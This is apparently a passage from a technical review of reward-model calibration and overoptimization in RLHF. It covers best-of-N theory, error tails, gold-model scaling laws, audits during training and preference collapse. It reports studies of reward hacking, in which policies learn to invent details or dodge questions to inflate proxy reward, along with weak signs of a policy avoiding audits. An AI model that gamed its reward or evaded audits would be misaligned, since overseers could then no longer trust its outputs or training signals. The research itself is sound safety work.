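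Kim and colleagues tested the method on survey data, not on language models. They predicted 15-year mortality in one US health survey from another survey whose participants died at a higher rate (27.7% against 17.6%). A standard machine-learning model missed the target's overall rate by 1.1 percentage points, and a version corrected for multiaccuracy missed it by 0.5. In another test, they predicted voter turnout and made the shift between populations steadily more extreme by raising the ratio of probabilities to higher powers. Lowering β also raises a policy's probability ratio to a higher power, apart from the normalization. A correction based on linear regression kept the error low. One based on decision trees worked when a decision tree generated the shift, but left considerable error when a logistic formula generated it. The class C therefore has to suit the shift, and for a policy that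 departs from the KL-optimal formula, nobody knows the ratio in advance.

### Unbiased scores and calibrated scores

A reward model whose errors average zero may not be safe to optimize, because unbiased scores are not necessarily calibrated. Scores are unbiased if answers of true quality q receive an average score of q, and calibrated if answers that receive a score of q have an average true quality of q.

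Suppose ten answers each have a true value of 0, and the reward model scores each with independent standard normal noise. The scores are unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. James Smith and Robert Winkler gave this example in 2006 and named the effect the optimizer's curse. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two answers and 1.03 with four.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the highest-scoring option's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value. This option scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's score, which averages zero. The average overestimate is smaller when the options differ more in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's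 Curse"*, replaced the figures they had published for that case, but the trend remained.

The effect also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, since an error shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out in selection.

Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by replacing it with the average true value of the options that would receive it. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their instruction to combine the estimates with prior expectations using Bayes' rule before choosing. If true quality and error both have a standard normal distribution, the correction halves every score. For the ten worthless answers, it sets every score to 0. The corrected scores are calibrated, so the preservation result applies to them.

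Halving every score doesn't change which answer best-of-N returns, only how good that answer appears. For the KL-optimal policy, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. The correction can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true quality is again standard normal. An answer with a score of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 2 has an expected quality of 0.4, while an answer with a score of 1.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected quality of 1.2.

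### Best-of-N as an average over score quantiles

Selection can thus improve answers even if the scores are too high. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when it will. Let u be an answer's score quantile among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at that quantile. When scores have no ties, the best-of-N weight N·u^(N−1) derived earlier gives an average true reward of

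$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Gui and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work. As N grows, the average comes to depend almost entirely on the highest quantiles.

The weight is the same function of u for every prompt, so averaging Q over prompts is safe, unlike pooling answers by raw score. In the example with prompts A and B, the top tenth of answers are correct 85% of the time on A and 35% on B. The averaged curve therefore ends at 60%, the accuracy that strong optimization produces. *InfAlign* gives KL-regularized training the same property by basing the reward on the quantile. If the reward is log u, the KL-optimal weight is proportional to u^(1/β), which matches the best-of-N weighting when β = 1/(N−1).

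Gui and colleagues then ask what one more draw adds:

$$V(N+1)-V(N)=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

An additional draw changes the selected answer only if it beats the current winner. The probability that all N earlier draws fall below quantile u is u^N, and the probability that the new one lands above it is 1 − u. When both happen, the selected answer moves from below u to above it, and its Q changes by however much Q rises or falls at u.

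Their main theorem is that, as N grows, V(N) changes direction no more often than Q does. If Q never falls, more draws never lower V(N). This holds for every reward model that is calibrated for each prompt. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) also has at most one peak, because each additional draw shifts weight towards higher quantiles, where Q is falling. Once another draw stops helping, no later one will help, so a developer can stop there. But V(N) may show no visible decline at the values of N in use even if Q falls at the highest quantiles.

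### How the tails of the errors decide the outcome

Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on how the reward model errs. Gui and colleagues analyse scores that equal a bounded true reward plus an independent error. A very high score could come from a good answer with a large error or a bad answer with a slightly larger one. Which is more likely depends on how much less likely the slightly larger error is.

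With Gaussian errors, a worse answer becomes far less likely than a better one to receive a given score as scores increase, so the highest scores identify the best answers. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the ratio between the two likelihoods approaches a constant. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student-t errors, the two likelihoods become almost equal, so an extreme score contains almost no information about quality. If half the reference policy's answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, the rest have a true reward of 0, and the errors have scale 1, the paper's formula gives these probabilities that an answer is correct.

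| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 73% | 52% |

Best-of-N therefore keeps improving slowly under Gaussian errors and levels off under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, it eventually does no better than a random draw. In this example with Student-t errors, the best N is 11.

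These conclusions assume that good and bad answers have equally noisy scores. If bad answers have noisier scores, even Gaussian errors can make selection worse than a random draw. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. An answer with a score of 1 is then correct 77% of the time, but an answer with a score of 3 is correct only 6% of the time, because correct answers almost never score that high.

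Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had earlier shown that error tails also matter for KL-regularized training. They prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy's probability of a score above t is 1/t³, a policy that raises the frequency of scores above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand gains about 15 points of average reward with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Raising the frequency of scores above a million to one in 100,000 produces the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

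If true reward has a light tail, its average stays close to the reference policy's. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that the policy becomes harmful. Kwa and colleagues caution that other policies also have a high reward, so training might find better ones.

For light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality, they prove that true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that it has no upper limit. The KL-optimal policy weights each answer by exp((quality + error)/β), which splits into one factor for quality and one for error, and independence lets the error factor average out. At a given β, the policy's answers therefore have the same distribution of true quality as if the reward had no error, although the KL divergence is larger. This argument requires the average of exp(error/β) to be finite. Under heavy-tailed errors, that average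 is infinite at every β, and the KL-optimal policy does not exist. Under Laplace errors of scale b, it is finite only for β above b, and true quality approaches the same plateau as under best-of-N as β falls toward b.

Real reward models have finitely many possible inputs and therefore bounded scores, so their scores can only be approximately heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores on text from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences that one of them, Starling-7B, would overrate did not find an efficient exploit. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence.

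Real policies nevertheless show overoptimization, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality. In an example they give, true quality is standard normal, and the score has additional Gaussian noise only for answers within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, so selection cannot push quality beyond one standard deviation above average. (They give the limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1.)

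### Tests on simulated and real answers

Gui and colleagues first simulated best-of-N with up to 512 draws, using eight error distributions and six levels of correlation between score and true reward. When true reward was uniformly distributed, the quality of the selected answers showed a statistically supported decline in all 24 settings with the heaviest tails and in no Gaussian or Laplace setting. For the heaviest tail, making the reward model more accurate by raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and made the later decline smaller, but did not prevent it. In separate simulations where bad answers had noisier scores, the quality of the selected answers declined even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

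They then scored 256 answers to each of about 1,800 mathematics problems with four open reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none showed a supported decline in accuracy. When they were given only the answer, accuracy with Tulu-3 8B peaked at N = 4 on the harder problem set and had fallen 6 percentage points by N = 256. The missing question was probably not the only cause, because this test also presented the answer as if a user had written it, and replacing the question with a placeholder in the normal format caused no supported decline.

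A larger test used public data with 32 answers per prompt from each of four models released in 2024. It scored them with 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on programming, the top eighth of answers by score were less accurate than the average answer. With Eurus-7B picking the highest-scoring of N answers, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen 6 points by N = 32. Selection with Starling-7B lowered accuracy from the start, by 17 points at N = 32, even though Kwa and colleagues had found a light tail in its scores on ordinary text. The shape of the score distribution alone is a poor guide, because it does not show whether the highest-scoring answers are good.

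In all six cases, the reward model ranked between 39% and 54% of pairs correctly, which is close to chance or worse. An ordinary accuracy test would also have revealed these failures. The public data therefore contain no clear example of the hidden failure seen in the simulations, where a reward model ranks well overall but fails on the highest-scoring answers. The failures also depended on the policy. Eurus-7B's top-scoring programs were 13 points more accurate than average when they came from Llama 3 8B and 13 points less accurate when they came from Claude 3 Haiku. Wrong programs with high scores were longer than other wrong programs and more often included documentation.

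Gui and colleagues turned this measurement into a rule for limiting N. They split the prompts in half and, on one half, compared the average accuracy of the top four of each prompt's 32 answers with that of all the answers. If the top four did worse, they picked the N that worked best on that half and tested it on the other. Compared with always using N = 32, the rule gained 9 points on the six failing combinations and 0.9 points across all 65. Favoring high-ranked answers without always taking the top one did about as well. Plain ranking accuracy predicted where limiting N would help almost as reliably.

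The rule requires correctness labels, and a sample of 32 answers per prompt cannot certify any N above 32. If a reward model errs only on the top 0.1% of answers, those errors lower average accuracy by at most 1.6 points at N = 16 but by up to 63 points at N = 1,000.

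## Measured gaps between proxy and true reward as optimization grows

To test whether a reward model's accuracy survives optimization, researchers need to know how good the optimized answers really are. Most studies measure this with a larger reward model or an answer key instead of costly human judgements.

### Experiments with a gold reward model

Later studies follow the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

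Proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon the gains run out. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain the square root in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A small policy change of size δ alters the reward in proportion to δ but the KL divergence in proportion to δ², so early gains are proportional to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

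The formulas also imply how far optimization can go past the peak before gold reward falls back to its starting level. This happens at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-N and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Because KL divergence grows only logarithmically with N, a best-of-N curve that peaked at N = 100 would not return to its starting level until N reached about 5 million.

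Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold for very small changes to the policy, because its slope at zero is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, which fell smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient a barely depended on size, so a larger proxy gave roughly the same early gains but sustained them for longer. More data also helped, although the coefficients followed no clear pattern as data increased. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

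Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that an ordinary held-out test predicts how well a proxy withstands optimization. Proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons tended to reach similar gold rewards at N = 1,000, whatever their mix of size and data.

Calibration carried over less well to the optimized policies. After the experiments, the researchers rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted preferences matched the gold model's confidence on validation pairs as closely as possible. The rescaled scores still overstated gold reward, and the gap grew as optimization continued.

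Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because they would leave gold reward at a constant fraction of proxy reward.

They also found that PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-N for the same change in gold reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure across methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold reward reached at a given divergence, and only made training converge earlier, much like stopping a run early. They warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

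The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same size. The comparison covered only these two policies.

The same curve appears when policies are trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error is half that of a quadratic fit.

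The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a reward model. It may share errors with the proxies, which would make the measured gap too small. The gap also excludes any difference between what raters choose and what people want.

### Separate halves of the data, and a check with people

Half a year earlier, Bai and colleagues had tested for overoptimization using only human comparisons. They split their data in two, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized a policy against the first model and scored its answers with the second. The two models agreed closely for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's average score rose above the second's, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization.

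This test can miss errors. Both halves came from the same raters and the same kinds of answers, so both models could overrate answers with the same flaw, and their scores would then rise together. The researchers acknowledge this and, for a more rigorous test, asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of a policy taken during training. The policy did improve, but not by the amount the reward model predicted.

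Their calibration results are consistent with this. Reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out pairs overall, but less so at high scores, where they had seen few examples. Accuracy also fell as the answers improved. The final reward model picked the preferred answer in 74% of held-out pairs from the initial models, 70% of pairs from best-of-N selection, and 67% of pairs from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Some of this decline occurs because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, not because of exploitation.

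Bai and colleagues responded by collecting new comparisons from their latest policies about once a week and retraining. In a controlled test, they trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial models, and another on an equally large mixture that included answers from optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which nobody had checked.

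### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the law for data that the 2022 study lacked. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt can use a share p of the answers. A policy that learns from M comparisons and moves at most K nats from the reference policy can then gain no more than

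$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With K nats, no policy can gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information. The data also limit the gain. M comparisons include at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the roughly 2pM answers that appear in the data and suit the prompt. The best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, so this second limit is about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

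This ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, it is 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons, 3.9 with 100,000 and 4.5 with a million. Each tenfold increase in data justifies at most another 2.3 nats of divergence, which for best-of-N means a tenfold increase in N.

To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons. This proxy is calibrated, so its average score equals the average true reward at every K, and optimizing past the ceiling neither raises nor lowers true reward. Limited data can therefore explain why gold reward stops rising but not why it falls, which happens because real training does not produce this ideal proxy.

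In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They trained each size of proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Reweighting the answers with the KL-optimal formula gave nearly the same results as best-of-N.

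There is strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence for this exact formula. A linear function of log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy. It fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The √(log M) formula fitted significantly better only for the two larger proxies when they were trained without noise.

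Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the improvement may come from this variety. The researchers also used the gold reward to locate each peak, which a developer could not do. They did not train a policy or use human labels, and they name both as next steps.

### What the unbacked reward consists of

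Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies and examined what they learned to do. They borrow the economic term "rent" for proxy reward that gold reward does not back. They calculate it as proxy reward minus gold reward, after scaling each to have a standard deviation of one on answers from the starting policies. Their main measure, the unbacked share of the gain, is one minus the ratio of the rise in gold reward to the rise in proxy reward. It is 0 if the two rise equally, 1 if gold reward does not rise at all, and more than 1 if gold reward falls.

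The policies and proxies were built from Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the gold reward was the average of two larger reward models. Training ran for 600 steps for every combination of policy and proxy, with a KL penalty and three random seeds. Gold reward levelled off but hardly fell. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while proxy reward kept rising. The unbacked share in that run grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end.

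The researchers attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In extra runs with a single seed, gold reward fell by 0.07 standard deviations from its peak under a weaker penalty, and by less than 0.01 under stronger ones. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their runs, which may be why they saw a clearer fall.

Some of the unbacked share would be expected without exploitation. The proxies correlated with gold reward at about 0.71 on this scale, so about 30% of the gain would have been unbacked even if the two had followed the linear relationship implied by that correlation. The final shares were higher, between 41% and 66%.

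Before training, the researchers had matched the Qwen and Llama proxies so that both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Policies trained against the two proxies still behaved very differently. The researchers asked each policy 300 factual questions, and also asked it about 300 things that do not exist, such as studies, laws and towns.

| Policy | Proxy | Unbacked share of gain | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
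|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before optimization | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | before optimization | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy scored confident, specific answers higher than admissions of uncertainty, and its policies learned to invent details. The Llama proxy rewarded responses that looked diligent, and its policies learned to explain how to find an answer without giving it. Two reward models with the same test accuracy thus pushed the same policy in opposite directions. The earlier evidence that held-out loss predicts robustness came from proxies of a single model family and concerned only the average gold reward.

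Sycophancy did not grow. Both proxies gave about the same score to answers whether or not they followed a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold models scored answers that did not follow it much higher. This agrees with the covariance identity, which predicts that optimization leaves a fault at its starting level if the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes it.

The proxies also scored answers from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. This bias did not grow under optimization either, as expected, since all of a policy's answers get the same bonus.

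More training data reduced the unbacked share. With best-of-64 selection, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to a bad policy, because errors on rare answers barely affect the average. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) work out when this can happen. They define a policy's regret as the gap between its true reward and the best possible, divided by the range from worst to best. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

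The main condition is that a distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret at or above the limit and the answers it can give make up less than ε of the distribution. The proof constructs a reward model that gives those answers the highest score and is correct on all others. This model errs on less than ε of the data, so its average error is below ε, yet the bad policy is optimal under it.

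For a chatbot, the bad policy might answer dangerous requests in an unusual style, such as with an emoji in place of every space. Raters would rarely see such answers, so a reward model could overrate them with almost no increase in training error. If there are 100 such non-overlapping styles, at least one makes up 1% or less of any training data, so no training distribution is safe when ε is 1%.

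Fluri and colleagues also prove that a small enough ε guarantees low regret if the training distribution gives every prompt and answer some probability. But ε has to shrink in proportion to the smallest of those probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers, so the required accuracy cannot be achieved.

Penalizing departures from a reference policy does not remove the problem. They prove a similar result for penalized optimization, though it requires the bad answers to be even rarer, by a factor that depends on the penalty. If one in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers has a harmful style, and the reward model overrates only those answers, by one point, its average error is 0.001. Yet under the KL-optimal formula, with β = 0.1 and all else equal, 96% of the optimized policy's answers would have that style.

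These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low average error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. The researchers expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and they offer the results as one possible explanation for failures such as jailbreaks.

### Checking answers during training

One remedy is to check the policy's own answers during training, since a flaw becomes easier to find as the policy exploits it more. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing a random share of the Qwen policy's training answers. An audited answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a penalty if its unbacked reward was above a tolerance. They varied the audit rate and scaled the penalty inversely, so the expected penalty stayed the same. Two language-model judges then compared the final policy's answers with those of the starting policy.

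| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | Win rate over starting policy | Unbacked share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| All (gold reward only) | – | 75.7% | below 0 |

The win rate rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). The researchers suggest that rare, heavy fines make training erratic because a few fined answers dominate each update. Auditing 2% of answers halved the unbacked share but barely improved judged quality, so a smaller gap between proxy and gold reward does not guarantee better answers.

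More audits also put more gold reward in the training signal, which could explain part of the effect. With 5% audits and no fine, the win rate was 68.0%, so the fine seems to matter more than the extra gold reward at that audit rate. There was no comparison without the fine at 20% audits.

The researchers also tried auditing only the answers on which the Qwen and Llama proxies disagreed most. This gave a win rate of 73.1%, but the audited share grew from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed, and the method was no more efficient per audit than random checks. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, a possible sign that the policy had begun to avoid audits. The evidence for this is weak because the interval for the difference from random audits includes zero.

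### A direct test of calibration during training

Unlike these studies, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) recorded calibration error on the policy's answers step by step. It used mathematics problems, where an answer key shows whether each answer is correct. Its reward model, a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer trained for making decisions, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the key. Agnihotri and Kapoor corrected these probabilities with two parameters, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then left the model unchanged.

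They used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The training produced 25,600 answers, which they checked against the key without using the results in training. For comparison, they repeated the training with a "softmax judge", which takes its probabilities directly from the next-token predictions of the same underlying language model.

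| | ECE on the labelled answers | ECE on the policy's answers | Average score minus accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0.048 | 0.074 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Softmax judge | 0.062 | 0.141 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The decision model's scores stayed slightly below the true accuracy throughout, and the gap did not widen. If the policy had been learning to exploit the model's errors, the scores would have risen above the true accuracy. On a separate set of 500 problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

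The table also shows that an audit on labelled answers may miss differences between reward models. The two models had similar calibration errors on those answers, but one model's error was almost twice the other's on the policy's answers. These figures do not show how much of the increase in error came from optimization, because other models wrote the labelled answers. The steady gap during training is better evidence that optimization did little damage.

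This test was easy in some respects, because the run was short and the policy changed only moderately. The results come from one random seed, one small policy and one subject, and the reward model was many times larger than the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the decision model.

Calibration was worse in a second run, which used only the 1,758 training problems that the starting policy mostly failed. Over 50 steps, the decision model gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were, and its ECE was 0.11. The policy still improved by 1.9 points on the separate test set. Training on the answer key improved it by 3.1 points, but with only one seed, the gap between the two could be due to chance.

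This matches the earlier example of pooled calibration, in which a reward model was overconfident on hard prompts. Hard problems made up almost a third of the first run's training set, so its slightly low average probably combined scores that were too high on hard problems with scores that were too low on easy ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the two parameters on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They have not tried this during training, but on a fixed set of programming answers, a refit of that size lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

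## Whether the policy reproduces the split in human preferences

A reward model can be calibrated to opinion as well as to correctness. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A then scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B. A policy trained on these scores usually doesn't give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

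### When the shares match

If a share p of people prefer A, the score gap is log(p/(1−p)), and the KL-optimal policy has the odds

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the optimized policy gives A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, even a 51 to 49 split in human preferences becomes 98 to 2 in the policy's outputs.

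The policy matches the human split when these odds equal p/(1−p), which requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}=\Big(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At β = 1, the right side is zero, so the reference policy must give both answers equally often. At a smaller β, it must favor the answer that fewer people prefer. The table shows what happens to the 60–40 split with other reference policies.

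| Reference policy gives A | Result at β = 1 | Result at β = 0.1 | β that would give 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% | 0.08 |
| 20% | 27% | 94% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 60% | 98% | 1 |
| 55% | 65% | 99% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% | none |

In the last row, the reference policy already favors A more than people do, and any optimization makes the policy favor A even more. The required β differs from prompt to prompt, so a developer cannot fix the problem by using one tuned β for the whole training run.

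Because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, it returns A equally often whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A.

### Preference collapse and a regularizer that matches the split

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually disregards a minority preference. Its main point is that this happens even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better preference data would not prevent it. The bias comes from the reference policy, and replacing the KL penalty with another measure of distance from the same policy doesn't remove it. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the optimum of the training objective is still the wrong distribution.

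They propose changing the penalty so that training produces a preference-matching policy, which they define as one that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). The odds between any two answers then equal the odds that people prefer one to the other. They prove that if the penalty term depends only on the probability the policy gives an answer, it must be −log π(y|x) to produce this policy, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over answers, this term is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its answers are. The resulting objective, the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x), is equivalent to ordinary KL-regularized training with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, so the optimum of that training is also the matching policy.

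For a language model, however, "uniform" means uniform over every possible string of tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it chooses among at each step) reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. They therefore use the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability is above a threshold α, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere.

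They tested this conditional version with PPO on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. For each test prompt, they generated two answers and measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's prediction. At β = 1, the best threshold lowered the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT. The paper's headline 41% improvement for OPT comes from runs at β = 0.1. In those runs, they divided the rewards by β before computing the target, so the target was a much sharper split than the one the reward model had learned.

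The match was still far from exact, and there were side effects. At β = 1, the Llama answers became more than twice as long, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term is supposed to raise it. The thresholds, between 0.1 and 0.5, make sense only for single tokens, because whole answers of this length almost never have a probability that high. The theorem concerns whole answers, so it doesn't directly cover the experiment.

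The probabilities of answers are also difficult to treat as opinions. The reference policy's preference between two sampled answers was usually close to 0 or 100%, which Xiao and colleagues tentatively attribute to length, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Many different answers can also express the same opinion. Suppose 60% of people prefer opinion A to opinion B, and A has three equally good wordings while B has one. A policy that matches the human split on every pair of answers will express A with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time.

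### Why the optimum favors so few answers

Mode collapse is the broader tendency of a trained model to give one kind of answer when several would be acceptable. Researchers have often blamed imperfect training or the direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with common settings, even the exact optimum often isn't diverse.

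One reason is that developers use a small β. At β = 0.001, a value the paper describes as common, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that were equally likely before optimization makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times more probable than the other.

Collapse can also occur when rewards are equal. In mathematics training, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. Two correct answers then keep the same relative probability they had under the reference policy, so a solution that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer at every β. Similarly, if people are evenly divided between opinions A and B but the reference policy favors A by 15 to 1, the optimized policy will still give A 94% of the time.

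GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the KL penalty, so that it averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's, changes the formula for the optimum but solves neither problem. Some researchers had hoped this reversal would preserve variety.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. It picks one of them as an anchor z and gives every other good answer y the reward

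$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Substituting this into the KL-optimal formula cancels π_ref(y), so all the good answers become equally likely. That is a different goal from matching human preferences. If A and B both pass the threshold, MARA splits 50–50 between them even when people split 60–40. A reward of β(r − log π_ref) would give 60–40, but its optimum is the same as the matching policy of Xiao and colleagues, so it has the same problem with gibberish.

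In the simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. All but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. Many of the MARA runs produced both about equally often. In theory, the exact optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio between the two numbers, so training itself must have added to the collapse.

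The results on creative chat prompts were less clear. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave per prompt. The count was 4.0 before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after two standard algorithms, and 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the 4.6 stands out. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell under every method, including MARA. However, MARA's answers scored higher on a second reward model not used in training.

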